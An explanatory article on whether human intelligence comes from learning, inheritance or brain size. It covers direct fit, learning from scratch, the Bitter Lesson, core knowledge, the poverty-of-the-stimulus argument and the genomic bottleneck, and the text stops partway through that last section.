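# Is human intelligence learned from data, and do neuron counts measure it?

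## What neurons, synapses, data and scale mean in this debate

Human intelligence is the set of abilities with which people perceive, remember, reason, speak and solve problems. Neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists have long disagreed about where those abilities come from. The debate now also draws on artificial neural networks, which are computer programs loosely modelled on the brain. Such a network typically starts from random settings, learns its skills from very large amounts of data, and generally becomes more capable as engineers enlarge it. Some observers infer that people likewise get their intelligence from the data they take in over a lifetime, and that they are more intelligent than other animals because they have more neurons and synapses.

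This inference conflates two questions. The first is how much of human intelligence comes from experience, how much from inherited organisation, and how much from physical processes in the living brain, such as electrical waves and noise. The second is whether the number of neurons and synapses explains how intelligent a creature is. Answering one doesn't settle the other, and researchers hold most of the possible combinations of answers.

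The neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, give weight to both learning and size. They describe a brain that fits an enormous number of adjustable connections to an enormous number of observations. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, also puts learning first but cares much less about size. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paraphrases Sutton's objection to current AI: a machine with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computation. Patel's guest, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, credits progress in AI mainly to scale, but he says that the human brain "isn't just a blank slate" and that people get many of their starting assumptions from evolution. Amodei's remarks on scale concern machines, but a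 person could consistently believe both that brains depend mainly on scale and that evolution supplies many of their starting assumptions.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) attributes most animal behaviour to the genome and doubts that enlarging the networks of the time would be enough to reach even a mouse's intelligence. He also sees no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle missing from the mouse's, which means size could account for much of the difference.

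### Brains and artificial networks

A neuron is a brain cell that receives signals and sends electrical pulses to other cells. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* describes how one neuron releases chemical messengers into the gap between itself and a neighbour, which receives them on branching arms called dendrites. If the messengers excite the neighbour enough, a burst of electricity called a spike runs down its long fibre, the axon, and triggers the release of messengers at the far end. The connection between two neurons is called a synapse. Experience can change a synapse's strength, and the brain learns largely through these changes. Neurons also signal by how often they spike. For example, a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the further the animal's body stretches.

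The two parts of the brain that matter most for neuron counts are the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. The cortex, the folded outer layer, handles much of perception, language and planning. The cerebellum, beneath it at the back of the head, plays a large part in coordinating movement. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports the usual estimates for a human adult of about 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion of them, or 19%, in the cortex. The usual estimate for synapses is on the order of 100 trillion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that the published measurements can't narrow the total number of neurons further than a range of 61 to 99 billion.

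The location of neurons can matter as much as their total number. The review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) repeats a suggestion that human cognitive superiority might simply reflect having the largest total number of neurons. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. An explanation of human intelligence based on neuron counts therefore has to specify which neurons to include.

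An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on an output that depends on the sum. The weights, together with a threshold for each neuron, are the network's parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted. Parameters far outnumber neurons. Zador notes that if every neuron in a network connects to every other, *N* neurons have *N* thresholds and *N*² weights, so a thousand neurons already need about a million parameters. A small demonstration network built by Hasson and colleagues had 902 neurons and roughly 180,600 adjustable weights. People who compare brains with networks therefore usually match synapses with parameters. On that measure, a cubic millimetre of human cortex, with some 50,000 neurons and perhaps 6,000 synapses for each, holds about 300 million adjustable connections.

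The match is a convenience and covers only the number of connections, which are also arranged differently. *The neuroscience of transformers* (2026) notes that the cortex has dense feedback and sideways connections, whereas in many of the most successful early deep networks signals ran mainly in one direction, from input to output.

Training sets a network's parameters. A computer feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. The examples may have labels, such as the word "giraffe" attached to a picture of a giraffe. If they have no labels, training finds regularities in them. A network can also be trained by taking actions and receiving a reward signal based on the results. In machine learning, "data" covers the examples, actions and rewards, while for a person it covers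 everything that reaches the senses and the consequences of the person's actions.

Scaling means enlarging a network and training it with more data and more computation, and a scaling law is a measured rule for how the network's error falls as these grow. Amodei gave Patel a list of seven things that matter, including raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. He did not name the number of parameters, although more computation allows engineers to train larger networks. A neuron count describes only the size of a brain, not how much the animal has experienced, so even a perfect count would test only part of what people in AI mean by scale.

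### Four places an ability can come from

*Born to Learn* (2017), a review of artificial networks that evolve as well as learn, distinguishes evolution, development and learning as the three processes that produce a biological brain. The debate over brain waves and noise requires a fourth process, the brain's own moment-to-moment activity.

Animals whose genes build more useful brains leave more offspring, so over many generations of natural selection the genome accumulates instructions for building such brains. Those instructions are mostly rules for wiring, because the genome cannot list every connection in a brain as large as the human one.

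Development in the womb builds the brain from inherited instructions and largely fixes its number of neurons, which ties neuron count to inheritance. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (2020) links the size of the human brain to long growth before birth, and suggests that small changes in gene regulation may have been enough to extend that growth. Anyone who thinks brain size matters therefore accepts one inherited advantage, even if everything the neurons go on to do comes from experience. *Born to Learn* allows that development counts as a form of learning where signals from the senses and muscles influence it, so the boundary between the two is not sharp.

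Learning after birth changes synapses in response to what the individual experiences. The brain's moment-to-moment activity then uses the resulting circuits, and it can alter behaviour within seconds. Quanta Magazine gives the example of neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely through the brain and act over seconds to minutes. Their release from different branches of a single neuron can affect whether a mouse runs or stops. Researchers who think brain waves or noise contribute to intelligence attribute part of it to the physics of this activity.

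Recognizing a face draws on neurons, synapses, data and scale. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, divide the task into detection and discrimination. Detection means noticing that something is a face, from the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. Discrimination means telling one face from another by fine details.

Natural selection appears to have supplied much of our ability to detect faces. Human newborns prefer to look at a pattern of three dark patches arranged like eyes and a mouth, and so do newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also describe their team's recordings from neurons in young chicks, also without experience of faces. Many of these neurons responded strongly to the pattern and much less to upside-down or lopsided versions. The shared preference in such distantly related species makes an old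 inherited mechanism plausible, but it does not show that humans and chicks use the same circuit.

Newborn monkeys already have a map of the visual field in the cortex, laid out during development, in which neighbouring points in the eye's image correspond to neighbouring patches of tissue. Some researchers think that this map is all a brain needs to inherit. On their account, faces usually fall at the centre of gaze, where the map happens to suit their curves, and the brain learns the rest from experience. Kobylkov and Vallortigara answer that this does not explain why the central region has properties that suit faces, unless evolution shaped it for stimuli of such importance.

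People learn individual faces from experience. An adult knows roughly 5,000 faces, according to an estimate cited by Hasson and colleagues, and no genome could contain them. Infants also begin with a coarse mechanism for perceiving faces, which becomes tuned to the kinds of face around them, according to the review *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015). *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024) found no reliable preference for faces over many other kinds of image in the brain activity of infants aged three to four months. Other studies put the appearance of this preference at four to six months. The 2024 paper presents this timing as support for the view that the cortex needs experience with faces. The timing alone cannot prove that view, because a six-month-old has a more mature brain as well as more experience.

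The last contribution is the processing that happens while a person looks at a face. People are much worse at recognising a face in an inverted photograph, although turning the picture upside down changes neither their genes nor their memories. Recognition depends on processing the features together as a whole, and inversion disrupts that processing. The same processing can also make people see a face where there is none, as in the Moon.

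### Whether evolution counts as data

In the narrow sense, an ability is "data-driven" if it comes mainly from information a person takes in during life. Of the four sources, only learning clearly qualifies, along with whatever a fetus picks up through its senses. Knowing a friend's face is data-driven by this standard, unlike a newborn's attraction to faces.

Zador explains that machine-learning researchers use "learning" for any process that extracts regularities from input and stores them in parameters. Neuroscientists reserve the word for lasting changes in behaviour that result from an individual's experience, so they would not apply it to the genetic rules that wire up the retina. Evolution counts as learning in the machine-learning sense. It works like very slow reward-based training in which the reward is the number of offspring, and it has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals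 over hundreds of millions of years. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop and learning within a lifetime as an inner one. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both, and he suggests, half seriously, that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

If evolution counts as a source of data, a newborn's attraction to faces is data-driven too, and the comparison with machines changes. Language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any person hears or reads. Amodei acknowledged this gap to Patel and suggested that training falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that if evolution gives each person something like a pre-trained model, it may be misleading to say that humans learn without supervision. By this broader count, a child who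 learns a word from a few examples also relies on data from evolution.

How far the comparison holds depends on what evolution passes on. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, an ability he took to be built in. He called the initial training of a language model "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that gave animals their start. Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas this training supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that this was a fair point, but replied that the network also acquires general machinery for solving problems as it picks up facts. He said that only the machinery is wanted.

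*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) supports the idea that inheritance can make a better learner. It used a simulation model that separates evolutionary optimisation from learning within a lifetime. Networks with an evolved starting structure learned their task about ten times faster. In one of the simulations, however, the units represented coarse connections between parts of the mind, so the result cannot show how evolution shapes individual synapses.

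Zador himself notes that experience can change a synapse directly, while evolution reaches the brain only through the genome and its wiring rules. The wider sense hides this difference, and it also answers the question of origin almost by definition. Inherited circuits count as data-driven, and so does any use the brain makes of its waves or its noise, provided that selection favoured it. The claim that intelligence comes from data then excludes very little, whereas under the narrow sense it still has to be tested.

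## The case that the brain learns its intelligence from data

The view that human intelligence is data-driven in the narrow sense faces an old objection. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologists he influenced argued that a child's experience is too sparse and ambiguous to explain what the child learns to do, especially with grammar, so inherited rules must supply the rest. Defenders of the data-driven account reply that experience is much richer than this, and that a learner with enough adjustable connections can learn from it without built-in rules.

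### Fitting the world without its rules

Hasson and colleagues call this kind of learning "direct fit". Their argument depends on the difference between interpolation, which is predicting a new case that lies among cases the learner has already met, and extrapolation, which is predicting a case outside that range. If a set of points follows the parabola *y* = θ₀ + θ₁*x* + θ₂*x*², someone who works out the three θ values can predict *y* for any *x*. Averaging neighbouring points can also work well between them, but it gives no basis for predicting beyond the last one. Hasson and colleagues think that everyday experience covers such a wide range of cases that most new situations fall between old ones, whereas psychologists long assumed that experience supplies few points and that people need to extrapolate.

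They illustrated this by training their small demonstration network on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with *x* between −5 and 5, and testing it from −15 to 15. The network predicted new points inside the training range as well as the sine formula did, but it failed outside that range because it had never found the formula. They then replaced the wave with an arbitrary curve and trained the same network on 30,000 points spread from −15 to 15. It predicted 30,000 new points accurately, although the curve had no simple formula. Another type of network, which learns to continue sequences, gave a similar result. After training on waves between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles a second, it could continue waves of 3 and 4 cycles, which the researchers had left out of the training data, but not waves of 1, 2, 5 or 6.

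These curves had a single input, but a child's surroundings vary in countless ways at once, so covering them takes far more examples. Hasson and colleagues' harder case is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. Its engineers trained it on 200 million images of 8 million people, without giving it any rules about eyes or noses. It reached 95–99% accuracy on common tests and recognised people who were not in the training images. According to Hasson and colleagues, the same network does poorly on East Asian faces if it trains only on Western ones, and people show a similar bias. They predict that a FaceNet trained on 5,000 people and a few million images, which is closer to a human's exposure, would perform more like a human, but they did not test this in the paper.

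A large number of connections isn't enough. Hasson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised nearly all the image-label pairs but couldn't label new images correctly. When trained on the same images with the correct labels, it learned to label new ones too. Direct fit therefore needs a world with regularities, and dense and wide sampling of that world. The learner also needs many dimensions in which to encode its input, a useful training goal, and some constraint that stops it from fitting noise.

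*Direct-fit to nature* has since influenced work on animals. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* used simulations to argue that direct fit is a viable strategy for learning to see, in which the visual system gradually adapts to how one view follows another. This does not establish that chicks learn this way.

Hasson and colleagues treat direct fit as the foundation of fast, automatic abilities such as recognising faces and speaking, not as a full account of the human mind. People also discover laws of nature and reason about situations unlike any they have met, which requires extrapolation. They leave open how explicit reasoning develops from direct fit. This is a large gap in a theory of intelligence, since reasoning about the unfamiliar is much of what people mean by intelligence.

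### One tissue, many jobs

Rich experience would help only if the brain is a general learner of this kind. Jacob Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, traces the main anatomical argument for this to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a simple and uniform architecture. An adult's cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. If every region works roughly the same way, the differences between regions must come largely from the signals each receives and learns from.

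In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Steven Byrnes (2026), a physicist who now works on AI safety, compares brain tissue with the transformer, the type of artificial network behind current language models. Engineers can train a transformer to produce text, images, music or robot movements. Byrnes says he cannot see how such uniform brain tissue could do such varied jobs unless it learned them.

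The cortex is only roughly uniform. Most regions have between three and six layers, a few have more, and the shapes of the neurons vary. Byrnes regards these differences as different settings of a single learning procedure. He notes that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. Two unrelated procedures could hardly blend this gradually and stay useful throughout, whereas an artificial network keeps working as engineers thin out some of its layers. However, the gradient is in the tissue, and we can only infer that similar tissue does similar computation.

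A reader of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* objected in a comment that specialised regions sit in mostly the same places in different people, and even in different species, and that damage to one of them can cause a specific disability such as face blindness, from which people often do not fully recover. Cannell accepts that the regular layout seems to favour inherited modules, but replies with evidence that cortex can take on new work, including an experiment in which researchers redirected visual signals to the hearing cortex of ferrets. The layout itself fits either view, because a uniform learner would also develop the same map in everyone if inherited wiring delivered the same kinds of signal to the same places.

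### Learning from scratch

Cannell proposes that the brain is a "universal learning machine". It starts with a prior (an initial leaning towards some models of the world over others), a utility function that defines what counts as a good outcome, and a learning procedure that keeps improving the machine's internal program by that standard. Cannell thinks that people acquire all significant mental procedures in this way, apart from a small library of simple inherited circuits. Cannell is arguing mainly against "evolved modularity", a theory popularised by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. It holds that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each of which natural selection shaped for a problem such as choosing a mate or watching for predators.

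Cannell argues that a genome cannot list every connection in a large brain, so it specifies whole modules and builds each one by repeating a simple pattern. The first visual area of the human cortex contains about 200 million neurons, but he sees no reason to think it needs more inherited instructions than a much smaller region. If his theory is right, many errors in human reasoning show what people have not yet had the time or motivation to learn, and education matters more than an inherited flaw.

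In *A Decade Later* (2025), Vast, the AI company that Cannell now runs, says the progress of data-driven AI has validated the essay. Vast is not a neutral judge of its founder's work. The progress of AI also shows only that general learners can acquire impressive skills, and a brain might acquire the same skills differently.

Byrnes makes a narrower, more testable claim. A part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. Similarly, a blank flash drive has no information to retrieve until someone puts some in. Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This includes the cortex and the striatum, a deep structure, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. The main exceptions are the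 hypothalamus and the brainstem, which are useful from birth.

If he is right, these older structures must produce almost everything useful that an inexperienced newborn does. Byrnes cites the psychologists Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control the movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He also warns that studies of infants are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music can also make newborns stick out their tongues. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb.

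Byrnes also argues from cells that seem to mix their inputs at random. He imagines an analyst who wants to predict the sales of a new restaurant from figures such as local unemployment and grocery prices. The analyst could first combine the figures at random in many ways, then train a network to pick out the useful combinations. Many neuroscientists think that granule cells, which are very small neurons, combine their inputs in a similar way. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of them. If their fine connections are random, natural selection cannot have prepared the next cells to use their output, so those cells must learn to. Byrnes infers the randomness partly from the small size of the genome, which is under a gigabyte. He also points out that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells, though he is not sure that the same holds for vertebrates.

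Byrnes says his confidence in the hypothesis comes mostly from the explanations it has given him across neuroscience and psychology, which others cannot easily check. Recordings that showed the cortex guiding useful behaviour before it had any chance to learn would count directly against the hypothesis, although he allows for minor exceptions.

### What the position leaves to inheritance

None of these writers believes that the brain starts as a blank slate. Byrnes lists what a cortex that learns from scratch would inherit: the rules for changing its connections and producing signals, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and when. He says his claim is compatible even with 50,000 different learning procedures in 50,000 parts of the cortex. Hasson and colleagues add the body, since a bat inherits wings and echolocation that determine what its brain can learn.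 They also note that evolution has largely fixed the circuits of the retina, which change little with experience.

Drives and reflexes are inherited too. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired "steering" part that sets the goals and rewards for learning. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Some inherited circuits also change with experience. A connection in the rat's brain strengthens each time the rat wins a fight, making the rat more aggressive. Byrnes regards this connection as little more than a counter and does not call the change learning from scratch.

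An inherited goal can make it hard to separate learned abilities from innate ones. Byrnes imagines a bird born with a sense of how a good song should sound but no knowledge of how to sing one. It learns by trial and error until its song matches that sense. Its brain has learned the song from scratch, yet most people would call the song innate, because the information about what to sing came from the genome. So evidence that a brain region learns does not show that the resulting ability is data-driven.

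Researchers disagree about which learning rule the brain uses. Engineers train artificial networks by backpropagation, which passes the output error back through every layer to work out how each connection should change. Byrnes thinks neurons can easily adjust one layer in response to errors, but that adjusting several layers this way is difficult and perhaps impossible. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* rejects the widespread belief that backpropagation is incompatible with the brain's biology, and cites longstanding proposals for reconciling them. If brains have no equivalent of backpropagation, the success of deep networks is weaker evidence about what a brain can learn.

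### The Bitter Lesson and learning from experience

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases its case for learning on the history of AI. Sutton describes researchers who built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech and vision into their programs. This always helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods based on search and learning overtook them as computing power became cheaper. The program that defeated the chess champion Kasparov in 1997, for instance, relied on massive search. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover ideas about space, objects and other agents for itself.

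The lesson applies less well to brains because it depends on a long fall in the cost of computation, which an animal can't wait for. Knowledge that helps only in the short term may keep a newborn alive. Sutton also notes that the successful vision networks kept some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. In *Richard Sutton*, his September 2025 interview with Patel, he called the lesson an observation about seventy years of history that might not hold for the next seventy.

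Many engineers see large language models as the best confirmation of the lesson, but Sutton has become a critic of these models. He told Patel that they learn what people said in some situation, whereas an animal learns from the consequences of what it does. In his account, an animal lives in a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. It can learn even when the reward is distant. A chess player, for example, learns to estimate the chance of winning. Capturing a piece raises that estimate, and the rise reinforces the move long before the game ends. Much of an animal's knowledge comes from the rest of the stream, as it observes how the world responds to its actions.

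Sutton's other recent statements stress this kind of experience over sheer scale. In IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, he describes more computing power as helpful but not central to intelligence. In July 2026 he told a conference in China that three-dimensional space and the laws of physics are features of this particular world, which an artificial agent should discover as an infant would, through its own actions, observations and rewards, according to the journalist Hu Hanyan (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. That month he also launched a company, Oak Lab, to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. A human brain uses roughly the same power. He insists on learning throughout life because the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its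 approximations, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. These are proposals for building machines, and it would take research on infants to show whether infants really learn this way.

### Other people's data

Squirrels and apes also learn from experience, but only people make semiconductors. Patel raised this difficulty with Sutton, citing a theory from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. A hunter in the Arctic has to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat so that it is safe to eat, and no single person could work out all the steps by reasoning. As Patel retold the theory, a culture works them out over many generations. Newcomers imitate their elders and perhaps make small adjustments, which others can then copy. Language lets each person learn from still more of others' experience, because people can describe things nobody present has seen.

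Sutton accepted this account of culture but thought it "a small thing" on top of trial and error and learning to predict. He also denied that infants begin by imitating, since nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes or which muscles make a sound. Patel replied that a child who tries to say a word can hear that it came out wrong, much as a language model compares its guess with the actual next word. Hasson and colleagues give other people a larger role than Sutton does. They think other people supply the right answers when a child learns to name objects, speak grammatically or read, and that this lets the brain quickly take in knowledge built up over generations.

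Culture counts as data even if data means only what reaches a person through the senses. It can explain how human abilities grow over a few centuries, which is too short a time for brains to change much. It explains less well why other apes have not accumulated a similar store of knowledge. An ape would first need to be able to absorb what others know, which may depend on a larger brain, inherited wiring, or both.

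### Why more neurons should help a learner

Even if the brain learns its intelligence from data, it doesn't follow that a larger brain should be more intelligent. Cannell says a small universal learner is in theory as general as one the size of a planet, though in practice size can matter enormously. Byrnes expects a general learning system to improve with size, while the counter that tracks how many fights a rat has won would gain nothing from extra neurons.

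In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks how having 150 billion neurons rather than 100 billion would help someone answer an IQ test question. A typical question shows a pattern of shapes, and the person has a minute or less to work out how it continues. Nobody needs stored facts to answer it.

A larger brain might store more patterns and solve a new puzzle by finding the nearest old one and extending it a little, which is close to direct fit. Alexander doubts this because thousands of practice puzzles improve a person's score only slightly. An ordinary person who has done that much practice remembers many more puzzles than a gifted person who has never practised, yet the gifted person still does better. Alexander also considers whether the useful patterns are much deeper, so that truly absorbing *Paradise Lost* would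 help with puzzles about shapes, but he finds this implausible. A defender of direct fit could say that the relevant experience is years of looking at and handling objects, but that would not explain why two people with similar experience differ, unless one brain learns more from it.

Alexander prefers an explanation in which concepts share neurons. He supposes that everyone has more concepts than neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. Researchers who study artificial networks call this polysemanticity, and they call the overlapping storage superposition. Sharing reduces precision, and a brain with fewer neurons must share them more. A friend whom Alexander quotes adds that in a crowded network, a pattern learned for one problem constrains how the network solves another, so improving at the first can make it worse at the second.

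Alexander suspects that precision also helps a person search for solutions. Someone working on a puzzle has to test many candidate solutions before the pattern of brain activity that represents the problem degrades into noise. If each neuron carries fewer meanings, the tests may be more accurate and the pattern may last longer.

His friend starts from the mathematics of approximation. A sum of sine waves can approximate any continuous curve over an interval, and a closer match needs more waves. Similarly, a brain that is too small may be unable to represent the right answer. A brain with more elements than the minimum is "overcomplete", so many different combinations of its elements come close to the answer. Learning then finds a good combination sooner, especially when the data are noisy. Byrnes's granule cells are a possible example, because having more random mixtures makes it more likely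 that some are useful. But an elephant's cerebellum has far more neurons than a human's, so if the number of elements were all that mattered, elephants should be extraordinary at whatever the cerebellum learns.

If extra neurons only add storage, larger brains should remember more and do better on problems that resemble old ones. The other explanations predict that larger brains have an advantage even among people who know the same things. If concepts share fewer neurons, people should confuse similar concepts less often. More room to search should help most with unfamiliar puzzles under time pressure, and an overcomplete brain should learn faster from the same experience. Alexander offers no experiment to distinguish between these explanations, and he knows of no study that has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons.

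The demonstration by Hasson and colleagues suggests a limit to all of them. Their network at first failed beyond 5. They gave it three times as many examples over a range three times as wide, and it then predicted accurately as far as 15 with no added neurons. On a direct-fit account, extra neurons would let a learner capture a more complicated world, but only broader experience would extend the range of situations it can handle. Two people with the same upbringing and different numbers of neurons should then cope with the same range of situations, and the person with more neurons should handle the complicated ones more accurately.

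## The case that the genome supplies much of the brain's intelligence

Learning by direct fit needs broad experience, yet many animals do difficult things with hardly any. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a young spider is ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. Researchers who stress inheritance infer that these animals start life with wiring that already works. They think human learning also depends on such wiring, though they disagree about how much is built in.

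### Competence soon after birth

Zador argues that children get too few labelled examples to learn to sort objects into kinds mainly from labels. One artificial network that answers questions about pictures trained on more than 10 million question-answer pairs. To match that within a year, a child would have to ask a question and hear the answer every few seconds, day and night. Many AI researchers concluded that children learn mostly from unlabelled sights and sounds, using some powerful algorithm that engineers have yet to discover.

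Zador accepts that such an algorithm may exist but doubts that it could be the whole explanation, because other animals have even less time to learn than children do. Many function well after a million seconds of life (less than twelve days), and some after 100,000 seconds (just over one day). He argues that even the cleverest algorithm would probably fail to extract so much skill from so little experience. He concludes that much of these animals' behaviour is innate and comes from circuits that evolution selected and the genome specifies.

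The second premise is hard to establish because that would require testing an algorithm nobody has found. An experiment with deer mice doesn't depend on that premise. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Upbringing can't explain the difference between the species, so inheritance probably does.

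Zador also explains why natural selection would favour innate skill. He imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If adults of both species perform equally well, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. In the model, it took several dozen generations for individuals with high innate skill to replace those who had to learn everything.

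Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long. Zador argues that learning is an advantage when it makes adults more capable, or when surroundings change too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Humans perhaps spend more time learning than any other animal, and Zador calls them an outlier, so the evidence for innate skill is clearest in the animals least like us.

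For humans, Zador instead claims that inherited wiring gives learning a scaffold. His model case is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region that contains "place cells", each of which becomes active when the rat is in a particular spot. These cells form a map when a rat pup first explores an open space outside the nest, so the ability to form a map is innate. The map's content is learned, and the cells form a new map in every new environment. Zador suggests that the brain's language areas may work similarly, with inherited circuits that let a child quickly learn the grammar and vocabulary of any language.

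A scaffold speeds up learning by ruling out possibilities. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but a formula with five adjustable numbers can fit all four terms exactly and give 42, or any other number, as the fifth. The learner needs either more terms or a preference for simple formulas. Such a preference is an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learner does well on every possible kind of data, so every successful learner has some bias. Cannell and Byrnes agree with Zador that the brain inherits biases, but disagree with him about how much specific behaviour comes with them.

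### Core knowledge and the poverty of the stimulus

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that humans inherit some knowledge of the world. In her theory of core knowledge, people start life with a few separate systems for representing objects, other agents, number and space. The system for objects represents a solid thing as still existing when it is out of sight. She reasons that young infants show such expectations before they have had much chance to learn them, and that the same expectations, with the same limits, appear in adults of different cultures and in other animals. Spelke concludes that evolution supplied these systems and that later learning, including school mathematics, builds on them.

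Both premises can be disputed. Infants in these studies have often had months of experience, and even newborns have had some in the womb. Agreement between cultures is weak evidence too, because people everywhere live among solid objects and could all learn the same things about them. Shared limits are harder to explain by shared experience. Adults and infants can both keep track of only a few objects at once, and they could not have learned that limit from the world. But the limit might come from a general restriction on attention or memory, which would be inherited without being knowledge about objects.

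Chomsky's objection that a child's experience is too sparse to explain the child's grammar is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A child has to find the correct rule of grammar among many possible rules.
2. The speech that reaches the child is limited, noisy and sometimes misleading, and it is compatible with most of the wrong rules as well.
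3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same speech.
5. Therefore children must have biases specific to language that guide them to the correct rule.

The standard example is the yes/no question. English speakers turn "The boy can swim" into "Can the boy swim?", which fits two rules. One moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can" or "will") to the front of the sentence, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Applied to "The man who did read the book will leave", the first rule produces "Did the man who read the book will leave?", and the second correctly produces "Will the man who did read the book leave?" According to research that Yang and colleagues cite, fewer than 0.1% of the sentences that adults address to children distinguish the two rules. Children older than about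 four and a half still consistently follow the correct one.

A second case concerns "wanna". English speakers accept "When do you wanna laugh?" but reject "Who do you wanna laugh?" as a way to ask who should laugh. Yang and colleagues found no sentences that would teach this restriction directly. Parents don't explain it, and they don't usually correct children who get such things wrong. Yet by about age four, children judge such sentences much as adults do.

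The argument is most vulnerable at the second step, because even a tiny share of the sentences a child hears can be a large number. Yang and colleagues take 10 million words as a low estimate of what a child has heard by age five. At five words per sentence, that is two million sentences, and 0.1% of them is 2,000. Children may also get indirect evidence for a rule from related constructions. Yang and colleagues found that networks without built-in grammar, trained on 10 million words with the direct examples removed, beat chance on all four classic cases they tested, though training on more text showed that the networks learn less efficiently than children.

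A different objection applies to the last step. The earlier steps show that children need some bias, which the no-free-lunch theorem already implies for any learner, but that bias could be a general preference for hierarchical patterns that also helps with planning or music. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011), Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, aim to find properties common to all human languages that reflect an "innate schematism of mind that is applied to the data of experience". On this description, what children inherit organises their experience but does not replace it.

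The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* points out that claims about innate grammar also have to fit evolutionary theory and neuroscience. Any innate bias, whether for grammar, objects or burrows, has to pass from parent to offspring through the genome, which has limited capacity.

### The genomic bottleneck

DNA is a chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds. Choosing one of four possibilities takes 2 bits of information, so the roughly 3 billion bases of the human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes.

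A complete wiring list would have to give the target of every synapse. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, or yes-or-no choices, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 100 billion. For 100 trillion synapses, the list comes to about 3.7 quadrillion bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's 6 billion. Zador puts the difference at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his own figures yield, and calls it the "genomic bottleneck".

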